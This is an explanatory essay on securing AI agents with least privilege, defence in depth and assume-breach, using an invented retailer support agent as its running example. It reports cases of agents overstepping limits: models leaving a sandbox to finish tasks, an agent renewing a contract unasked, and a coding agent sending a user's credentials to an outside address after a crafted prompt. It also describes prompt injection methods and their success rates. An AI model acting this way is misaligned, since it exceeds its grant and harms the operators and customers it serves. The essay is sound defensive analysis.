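# Defence in depth, assume-breach and least privilege in the design of AI agent systems

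## The three principles and what changes when the software is an agent

Designers of AI systems now apply three older principles of computer security: least privilege, defence in depth and assume breach. Least privilege means that each component holds only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Defence in depth puts several controls between a failure and its harm, so that no single control has to be perfect. Assume breach means designing as if an attacker or a fault has already compromised some component, so that the damage stays small and someone notices it and can repair it.

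An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each one. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, connects it to its instructions, its working material (the context), its tools and the environment in which those tools run.

### One tool call, and two kinds of control

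In an invented example, a retailer runs a support agent that reads 400 customer emails a day, can look up any of 50,000 customer records, can issue refunds of up to $500 and sends replies. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken. The harness combines the retailer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of the email, and passes them to the model. The model outputs a short structured line that names the lookup tool and an order number. This line is a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside the model. The lookup happens only when the harness carries out the request.

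The harness then reads the line, applies any rules the retailer has set, and queries the customer database with the agent's own credential. It adds the record to the context and runs the model again. The model outputs a call to the refund tool for $38, the harness checks the amount, and the payment system moves the money. The harness then runs the model once more to produce the reply to the customer.

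In this chain, only the harness and the systems behind it turn text into actions. If the refund tool rejects any amount above $500, no wording in the email and no mistake by the model can make it issue a larger refund. This rule is a deterministic control because ordinary software enforces it outside the model. A probabilistic control depends on a model's judgement, so it has a miss rate. An example is a classifier that screens emails for manipulation.

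The miss rate can be low. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by the AI company's engineers of how they secure their own agents, reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the defence. The invented support agent receives four times that many emails in a day, and anyone can write to a support address. Another of the company's controls, a classifier that decides whether its coding agent may run a command, misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. These are a vendor's measurements of its own products, and a retailer's numbers will probably differ.

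A deterministic control has no miss rate in this sense, but its rule can be wrong. Anthropic also describes a network filter that correctly applied its list of approved destinations while data left through one of them.

### Where the principles come from

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people shared. Their starting point was pessimistic. Testers had tried to get unauthorised access to a large number of general-purpose systems and had succeeded each time, and "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". The principles would make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them bear most directly on agents:

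- **Least privilege.** Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that completes the job. The main reason the authors gave was accident, not attack: the rule "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".
- **Fail-safe defaults.** Access decisions should rest on permission, not exclusion, so that everything stays closed until a rule opens it. A mistake in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly for years.
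- **Complete mediation.** The system should check every access to every object for authority. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request.
- **Psychological acceptability.** The protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

The remaining four are economy of mechanism (keeping the design small), open design (not relying on keeping the design secret), separation of privilege (requiring two separately held keys) and least common mechanism (sharing as little machinery between users as possible). Saltzer and Schroeder offered the whole list as warnings, not absolute rules.

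In *Security Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that nearly every textbook still included least privilege, but judged that complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer had a central place in practice. Complete mediation had lost its place, he argued, because no single platform now makes the whole decision. An email, for example, passes through a packet filter, then a virus scanner, then a spam filter. Agents partly reverse this because every tool call goes through the harness, which makes the harness a natural place to check each call, provided that the designer has left no other route to the tools.

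A program with modest authority can still misuse it on somebody else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

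In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks one of its authorities gets it to use that authority for them. The compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when the staff added the licence, and giving a working agent another tool is the same kind of change.

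Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved much either, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use the user's capability for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

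Defence in depth came to information security from military strategy. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying it to networks, and a US Joint Staff brochure from about 2000 explained the idea with medieval castles, whose builders added ditches, walls and towers as the threats changed. The NSA's own paper, *Defense in Depth*, observes that even the best security products have weaknesses, which an adversary will find in time. It therefore calls for several mechanisms, each of which presents a different obstacle and can both detect and stop an intruder. The Joint Staff similarly warned that repeating one method on successive barriers may fail against varied attacks. The NSA's example of layering, one firewall inside another, fits this advice rather poorly, although the inner firewall can apply finer rules. Under Smith's definition,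 an attacker must have to defeat several independent measures.

Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. Under it, one group of employees attacked the company's systems and another defended them. The reasoning in Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* was that a company should keep trying to prevent breaches but also expect that one is under way or about to happen.

Zero trust builds the same expectation into an architecture. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea from the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of defending a network at its edge, to John Kindervag, who coined the name at the research firm Forrester. Older corporate networks checked people at the boundary and trusted whoever had passed, so an intruder who got through could move about freely.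 Under zero trust, the system authenticates and authorises each request wherever it comes from, grants the least privilege that the request needs, and treats the network as already compromised.

### What an agent changes

The least set of privileges for a job is easy to define only if someone knows beforehand what the job involves. For most programs, an auditor can find this out by reading the code. An agent's model, however, picks the steps after it sees the input. The invented support agent needs one customer's record for a given email, but nobody knows which one until the email arrives, so the easy solution is to grant access to all 50,000. Better models do not remove this difficulty. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. This is a strong reason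 for fail-safe defaults, because a list of forbidden actions covers only the paths its author imagined.

Agents also receive instructions and data in the same channel. In the kettle example, the retailer's rules and the customer's email reached the model as one stretch of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction, although that person has no authority to give one. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection has an equivalent fix. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's explanation that inside a language model "there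 is only ever 'next token'", and reports its view that the attack may never be totally mitigated. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such methods as overlaying a distinction between the two on a technology that does not have it.

The centre prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The model closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but The Record's report on the guidance notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models. A programmer could have rewritten the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, and nobody can yet do that reliably inside a model. Complete mediation is also weaker, because the harness can establish that a refund request came from the model, but not whose words led the model to make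 it.

An agent also works quickly and with valid credentials. At one lookup a second (an invented rate), the support agent would get through all 50,000 records in under 14 hours, and each query would carry a valid credential. Anthropic observes that once a hostile tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Zero trust helps less here than its name suggests, because confirming the agent's identity does not establish whether it is doing what its operator wants. Rose and colleagues allow access rules to take account of unusual behaviour, but they exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes from their tenets, reasoning that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers, and a support agent's mail comes from customers.

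Older security controls still apply to agents, which read files, open network connections and start processes like any other program. An operating system can block any of these actions without information about what led the model to attempt it.

### Three sources of failure, one set of limits

Anthropic groups the security risks of agents by source. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox, a restricted environment, to finish a task. In an outside attack, someone attacks the agent through its inputs, its tools or the software that runs it.

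For the invented support agent, these might be an employee who tells it to refund a friend's order, a model that confuses two customers with the same surname, and a stranger whose email contains instructions. Because the causes have little in common, a control that looks for one can easily miss the others. But all three produce the same kind of request to the refund tool, with a customer, an order and an amount, so the $500 ceiling applies to each without anyone having to identify the cause. For the same reason, the term "compromised agent" covers any agent acting against its operator's intent, whether through attack, misuse or its own error.

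An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how a defence can fail when it depends on the cause of a harmful action. A researcher persuaded an employee to start the company's coding agent with a prompt the researcher had written. The task included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences relied on the user's intent, and the instruction had come from the user. According to Anthropic, only limits on the environment that denied the agent access to the credential file and a route to the outside address would have worked. This explanation does not depend on the 24 in 25 figure, which comes from one prompt in one exercise and is not a general failure rate.

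This argument has two limitations. A ceiling bounds the loss from an action but does not make the action right, so a $200 refund can still go to the wrong person. A restriction also protects against misuse only if the user cannot lift it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a process outside the sandbox determines for each command whether to enforce the restriction, and Anthropic concedes that a tired user's approval can switch it off. By contrast, the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had no component with the authority to grant an exception.

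### How the principles depend on one another

Least privilege limits the harm from each breach, but a designer who expects the agent to behave will grant it too much access. Access to 50,000 records looks harmless when a support agent opens only the record it needs. A designer who assumes breach plans for a compromised agent with the same access and considers its blast radius, the harm it can still do after the enforced controls have acted. The NCSC's advice follows this order. According to IT Brief UK, it told developers to assume that hostile prompts will reach their systems, and to control which internal systems an AI component can access and what actions it can trigger.

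Any single limit can have a bug or the wrong value, so defence in depth layers controls so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose the invented retailer relies on the model to refuse manipulative requests, on the harness to enforce the $500 ceiling, and on a separately run payment system to return money only to the card that paid. The model will sometimes comply with a manipulative request. Manipulation cannot change the ceiling, but a $40 refund that the customer doesn't deserve would still fall under it. The card rule catches a wrong destination that the other two controls would miss, so it adds more protection than a second ceiling would. The agent's authority still has to be limited, because if it could refund any amount, the loss would have no upper limit if every layer failed.

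## Estimating the damage when prevention fails

A control that stops 99.9% of attacks will still let one through if attackers try often enough. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. This is the simplest reason to think that detection and containment matter as much as prevention. However, the calculation is only roughly right, and the argument needs more support than the formula alone.

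### Repeated attempts in practice

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were roughly 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100, well below the 9.5% the formula gives for 0.1%. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because "roughly 0.1%" might mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%.

The formula may also overestimate the risk, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for the later Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If p had been the same on every task, the attacker should have broken about nine of the 14 at least once, but it broke only one, on which roughly 15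 of the 200 attempts succeeded. A single average p overstates the risk because extra attempts on a task that is already broken don't increase the number of broken tasks, and extra attempts on a task that hardly ever breaks increase it very little.

An attacker who learns from failures shifts the figure the other way, because later attempts are better than the first. The Opus 4.7 figures may not fully capture this. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan chose that benchmark's attacks from an existing pool, picking ones that had worked on several models. An attacker who spent a week working only on Opus 4.7 might have succeeded more often.

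Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. It now uses a newer one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The table compares the formula with testers' measurements. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
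| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | older | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | newer | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | newer | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | newer | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The measured rate is below the formula's result every time. The models have also improved a lot, although the two rows marked "older" may not come from identical versions of the test. OpenAI's own tests gave a result similar to the last row, which is Anthropic's measurement of a competitor's model and might otherwise be suspect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes, and about 0.05% for attacks typed directly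 into the chat.

The success rate for a single attempt can be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. In Gray Swan's coding tests, with both models reasoning at length before they acted, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, about three times the 2.34% against Opus 4.7. After 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 57.5% of scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.7. A retailer whose support agent reads 400 emails a day from strangers should ask a vendor for the success rate after hundreds of attempts.

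Prevention might eventually become good enough to make damage estimates unnecessary, but the test results so far don't establish that it has. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with its strongest safeguards on, which inspect both the content coming into the model and the actions going out. The result is impressive, but each scenario got only ten attempts. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, zero out of 129 is compatible with an attacker succeeding in about 2% of them. Professional testers had also developed these attacks against Opus 4.7 rather than Opus 5. In the coding tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in four of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, even with detectors screening what it read.

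Other defences have done much worse against people who could adapt to them. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, cites a study of 12 proposed defences in which human testers reached a bypass rate of 100%. McKerchar concludes that designers should assume an attacker has already breached the model and should contain the damage with controls outside it.

### When the instruction comes from the user

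All these rates are for instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the instructions came from a deceived user instead, and the theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs (p = 96%), so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt.

The researcher's email looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help with a task, and the prompt read like routine instructions. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. If that is right, a better model might still have complied, because the request looked legitimate from the information it had.

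So each route into the agent has its own p, and a low value for one route is little evidence about the others. For the invented support agent, a benchmark of hostile emails would not cover a message that persuades one of the retailer's own staff to give the agent a harmful task. The Anthropic exercise accidentally created another route when employees shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

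### What a compromised agent can reach

If some attacks will succeed, a designer needs to know how much damage they would do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three measures of that damage. The support agent in the table has the controls described earlier: a $500 limit on each refund and a payment system that returns money only to the card used for the purchase.

| Measure | OpenAI's definition | The invented support agent |
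| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable surface | Everything within the agent's reach: data, systems, possible actions and places it can send things | 50,000 customer records, the refund tool, and the inbox of anyone who writes in |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after the security controls have acted | Any number of undeserved refunds of up to $500 each, and the contents of any record, sent out in a reply |
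| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required | The same harm, continuing until a member of staff notices |

The maximum completed effect is so large because the agent can complete refunds without anyone else's approval. If a person had to approve every refund above $50, the agent could complete only refunds of $50 or less on its own. It could still complete many of those, so the retailer would also need a limit on the total.

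Approval gives the customer records less protection. OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and observes that approving the outgoing message does not undo the sensitive read or block disclosure through another permitted path. If a person at the invented retailer checked every reply, the agent would still have the records in its context and could disclose them through any other tool that sends data out. A designer therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

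Some effects don't show up in dollar amounts. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The payment rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the task of doing.

People can also easily underestimate how much an agent can reach. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helps the company's staff respond to security incidents. He estimates the blast radius by multiplying scope (how much the agent can touch) by severity (how bad the result would be). This agent could read production logs that held no personal data, post in the company's chat and draft a report. The worst outcome his team could construct was some mildly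 sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel.

In November 2025 the team moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had joined, then used the chat to ask another agent that could write code for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Clinton presents this as evidence that controls work on unpredictable agents, and the review did work. But the episode also shows that the team had underestimated the worst case, because their list of the agent's possible actions did not include getting code written. An agent's reachable surface has to include whatever it can ask other agents and people to do.

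### A model of the expected loss

OpenAI's measures describe how bad one compromise could become. To compare controls, a designer also needs to know how often the agent becomes compromised and how long it stays that way. A simple model puts these together:

L = λ(r·T·s + D)

L is the expected loss per year. The term in brackets is the loss from one hijack, which is one occasion when the agent starts to act against its operator's intent. Part of that loss builds up for as long as the hijack lasts, and part happens at once.

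| Term | Meaning | Controls that lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ | Hijacks per year | Model training, injection detectors, fewer untrusted inputs |
| r | Harmful actions per hour | Rate limits, approval of individual actions |
| T | Hours until someone contains the hijack | Monitoring, automatic stops, credentials that expire |
| s | Loss per action | Lower ceilings, narrower permissions, recovering the money afterwards |
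| D | Loss that is immediate and irreversible | Keeping data and credentials away from the agent, limiting where it can send them |

Suppose a hijacked support agent issues 60 refunds an hour at the $500 ceiling, and nobody stops it until the next shift arrives eight hours later. The loss is 60 × 8 × $500 = $240,000. With a $50 ceiling and a stop after 15 minutes, the loss is 60 × 0.25 × $50 = $750. The faster stop contributes more to this reduction, since it alone would cut the loss to $7,500, compared with $24,000 for the lower ceiling alone.

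Prevention lowers λ. Suppose four of the 400 daily emails carry an injection (an invented number) and each injection succeeds 0.1% of the time. That gives 1,460 attempts and an average of about 1.5 hijacks a year. The attempts don't have to be independent, because the average number of successes is n × p even when they influence one another. Leaving D aside, the expected loss is about $350,000 a year in the badly contained version and about $1,100 in the well contained one. To reduce the loss that far by prevention alone, the retailer would have to cut the success rate 320-fold, to about one attempt in 320,000. No result in the benchmarks above comes close to demonstrating a rate that low, but the retailer can set a $50 ceiling with one line in a configuration file.

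The retailer also knows λ less well than any other term in the model. It can choose the ceiling and the rate limit, and it can measure T by staging an incident, but it can't know how many people will attack it next year. McKerchar describes the threat as still mostly theory, since the best-known cases are research demonstrations, but he also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to work on the terms in the bracket first. A single large loss could bankrupt a small retailer even if its average annual loss is low, so it might ignore λ altogether and ask whether it could survive losing $240,000 at once.

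The available evidence on T is discouraging. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, which found that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. He compares a misaligned agent to an insider because both act with legitimate access, and argues that the response has to come within minutes. The comparison isn't exact, since switching off an agent is easier than investigating an employee, although someone has to notice the problem first.

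The model treats r and T as independent, but a careful attacker would lower r to increase T. The support agent averages about 17 emails an hour, so 60 refunds an hour would stand out in any count, but two might not. At $50 each, two refunds an hour for three weeks come to about $50,000, far more than the $750 from the fast attack. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that monitoring has to account for attacks that succeed through persistence, and that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Against a slow attack, a fixed daily budget for refunds would probably help more than a faster alarm, because it limits the loss per day even before anyone notices the attack.

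### Losses that cannot be undone

The case for detection is weakest for D. A retailer can sometimes recover a refund, but it cannot take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. OpenAI concedes that disclosure cannot always be undone. If the harm is complete before any alarm sounds, T has no effect on it, and only prevention helps.

This objection is right about only part of the loss, because an irreversible disclosure can still happen gradually. Suppose each leaked record costs the retailer $10, and a hijacked agent leaks one record a second (both numbers are invented). After 15 minutes it has leaked 900 records, at a cost of $9,000. After eight hours it has leaked 28,800, at a cost of $288,000. The retailer can't take back any of these records, but stopping the agent after 15 minutes instead of eight hours prevents most of the harm. Losses like these therefore belong in r·T·s,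 even though they are permanent. D covers only the harm from the first few actions.

Detection matters less than prevention for assets where the first action does all the harm. In the phishing exercise, for example, one outgoing message was enough to expose the cloud credentials. The owner can cancel a stolen credential to stop further use, but cannot undo what the attacker has already done with it.

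Despite this objection, the retailer need not rely on preventing the hijack, because it can assume that the hijack will succeed and still prevent the disclosure. Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the environment where the agent runs, nobody can steal them from there, whatever the cause of the failure. Clinton similarly argues that an attacker who has taken over an agent cannot get the data out if the agent can reach only addresses that the operator chose. He calls this restriction the strongest control against prompt injection.

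It would be much weaker for the support agent, which has to email strangers. The retailer can't block that route without shutting down the service. Limiting what the agent can read would work better, for example by letting it open only the record of the customer whose email it is answering. A successful injection could then expose one record instead of 50,000. Both measures are containment. They lower D without making the model harder to deceive.

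Sometimes no outside limit brings D low enough, and the only choice left is not to deploy. Anthropic says it judged the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview too high to ship in April 2026. It expects to release models of similar capability more broadly as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards mature.

### Impossible or only tedious

In its white paper on zero trust, Anthropic proposes a quick test for deciding which controls a design can rely on. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an otherwise unfavourable review of the paper, quotes the test as "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" and calls it the most useful thing in the document.

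Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) argues that many older controls work by friction. A human attacker faced with an extra step, a delay or a code sent by text message gets bored or runs out of time, but an attacker with an AI system can grind through such steps. The company therefore prefers controls that hold against "unlimited patience", such as hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path.

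By this standard, the model's own resistance to injection and the detectors around it only make an attack tedious. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 on computer tasks, with the model reasoning at length, the detectors reduced the success rate of single attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%. Within 200 attempts, the attacker broke seven of 14 tasks without the detectors and eight with them, a difference that Anthropic does not consider statistically significant. The detectors helped more in the coding tests, where they reduced the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 57.5% to 37.5%.

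*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that no attacker has unlimited patience, because running an AI system costs money and attackers have budgets. The reviewer grants that the test is "probably true enough" for now, but the objection deserves more weight. At p = 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt costs $1 (an invented figure), a successful hijack costs $1,000 on average. The attacker profits if the hijack brings in $240,000 but loses money if it brings in $750. Friction can therefore deter an attacker when the potential gain is small, and containment limits that gain.

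Cost is a weaker deterrent than this suggests. An attacker who finds a message that works can send it again, so the $1,000 may pay for many hijacks. Some attackers also want to cause harm or steal a particular secret, and don't care whether they make money. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 card that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, so a control that makes attacks tedious can give the defender time to respond, but only if somebody is watching for failed attempts.

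Rate limits show why the test must be applied carefully. Anthropic lists them among the friction controls, and they are weak barriers to getting in. But after a hijack, a rate limit directly reduces r, because it caps the number of refunds the agent can issue in an hour, however patient the attacker is.

The result of the test also depends on which outcome it is applied to. The $500 ceiling makes a single refund of $501 impossible, but a total loss of $240,000 is only tedious because it takes 480 refunds. If the payment system limited the agent's refunds to a total of $2,000 a day, losing $240,000 in one day would be impossible, and reaching that total would take about four months.

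## Giving an agent only the authority its task needs

An operator gives an agent a set of permissions, called a grant, which might include a $2,000 daily limit on refunds. Before writing such limits, the operator must decide whose authority the agent acts under, because a limit on the agent's own account does little if the agent can also use a manager's account.

### Whose authority the agent uses

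The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it borrow a person's login, but the agent then has all of that person's access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, discuss a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. An older kind of access token with general repository permission gives the assistant roughly 40 tools for every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools for that repository. They also cite a report that an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. With a borrowed login, the service also records the agent's actions as the user's, so the log doesn't distinguish between them.

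The operator can instead give the agent its own account, with fewer rights than any employee has. This works less well when one agent serves many people, because its account then needs enough authority for whatever any of them may ask. Suppose the invented retailer's warehouse staff may not look at customers' orders, but the support agent can. If a warehouse worker asks the agent for the orders, the database receives a valid request from the agent's account and returns them, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

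A safer design sends both the agent's and the user's identities with each request, and the service allows only what both may do. If a trainee at the retailer can refund up to $100 and the agent up to $500, the trainee can refund only up to $100 through the agent. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends including the agent's identity and the original user's context in the check on every tool call. Web standards are also beginning to support this. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes South and colleagues' extension of OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account, and OpenID Connect, the usual standard for confirming who a user is. The extension gives agents their own credentials with precise limits that an auditor can check.

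The customers who email the support agent have no login, and a sender's address is weak evidence of who wrote a message. The retailer could have the harness match the address to a customer record, treat that customer as the user, and send replies only to the address on file and refunds only to the card on file. Someone who forged the address might trigger a refund to the real customer, but would not receive it.

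Combining identities still leaves too much authority when both parties have broad access. A manager and the agent may each be allowed to open all 50,000 records, although the task concerns only one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes checking at each call whether the right person has authorised that specific action, rather than accepting a valid credential as sufficient.

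### Credentials and the brokers that hold them

OAuth access tokens are typically bearer tokens, so anyone who has one can use it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that any leak of such a token is therefore a breach. A designer can reduce the damage a stolen token can do by limiting how long it lasts, which service accepts it and which task it covers. A short lifetime alone may not help much. If a thief looked up one record a second, a one-hour token for the whole customer database would expose 3,600 records, while a token for one customer's record would expose only that record, even if it lasted all day.

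*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares four versions of a credential. The broadest names the user, the task and an expiry time, but no particular action or resource. A scoped version names those too. A key-bound version also requires proof that the sender holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. In the remaining version, an external policy checker approves or denies each request, and the service blocks the call if the checker's response is missing or malformed. The researchers wrote each task's permissions in advance, and the model could not extend them. Key binding passed all eight of its tests, but while it protects against someone using a stolen credential elsewhere, it does not stop a hijacked agent whose own harness holds the key.

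An agent can also keep authority after the task that needed it has ended. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the life of a grant. Suppose the support agent answers one customer and moves on to the next email while the first customer's token is still valid. A lookup of the first customer's record will then pass every check, although no task needs it. The harness should discard the token when it closes the email.

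A credential broker keeps secrets out of the agent's environment. When the agent requests a refund, for example, the broker adds the payment key to the outgoing request. A hijacked agent cannot copy the key, but it can still spend money by asking the broker to use it. Noyan's claim in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a credential which does not exist in an agent's context "cannot be misused" is therefore true only if nothing else will use the credential at the agent's request.

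The broker can become a confused deputy too. Suppose one broker serves both the retailer's support agent and a finance agent that pays suppliers, and it chooses a key by looking only at the destination. Any request to the payment service gets the finance key. A hijacked support agent can then pay a fake supplier, because the broker has the authority to make payments and cannot check whether the caller does. Hardy's remedy applies here too. Each request should carry proof of which agent is making it, for whom and for which task. The broker should use that proof to choose the key, and should check the action before attaching the key.

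Developers can't assume that their tools authorise each call an agent makes. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit, to see whether they authorise each call again, with its actual arguments, before running it. All three control by default which tools an agent has, but the paper concludes that agent frameworks expose tools without authorising individual calls, so a developer who gives an agent a refund tool has approved every refund the tool can make.

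### Four levels of permission

An operator can restrict an agent's permissions at four levels: the tools shown to the model, the calls the harness executes, the arguments of those calls, and the data they return. The table gives a policy for the hypothetical support agent.

| Level | The invented support agent's policy |
| --- | --- |
| Tools visible | Order lookup, refund and reply. If the sender matches no customer, the email goes to a member of staff instead |
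| Calls allowed | Up to five lookups and one reply per email. One refund per order, and only after a lookup of that order |
| Arguments | The order belongs to the matched customer. The refund is no more than the price paid or $500, whichever is lower, and the day's total stays within $2,000. The reply goes to the address on file |
| Data returned | Item, price and delivery status. No card number, home address or staff notes |
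| Anything else | The harness blocks the call |

The last row is default deny, Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. If the retailer later connects a tool for exporting customer lists and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool.

It is worth hiding tools that a task does not need. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that an injected instruction, an invented plan or a simple mistake can trigger a dangerous tool just because the model can see it. But a model can still output the name of a hidden tool, so the harness must also refuse the call.

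The levels back each other up. If an email causes the model to try to look up someone else's order, the argument rule blocks the lookup. If that rule has a bug, the harness still withholds the home address, and the reply still goes to the matched customer. However, a customer who falsely reports a broken kettle still gets a $38 refund, because the agent can't do its job without the authority to make that refund.

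The retailer could write the same rules into the agent's instructions, but then nothing outside the model would enforce them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84–96% of the security rules extracted from agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

### How Progent fits permissions to a task

A fixed policy suits the support agent because it does one job. A general assistant may summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, and a policy loose enough for both would be too loose for either. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a policy for each task and have ordinary software enforce it:

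1. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients.
2. Before the agent starts, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. At this stage it has read nothing from outside.
3. When the agent makes a call, Progent tests the "forbid" rules for that tool and then the "allow" rules. If none applies, it blocks the call and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else.
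4. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without access to the result, which could contain hostile text. Only if the answer is yes does it read the result and propose a new policy.
5. A solver compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it. If it adds any, Progent asks for approval.

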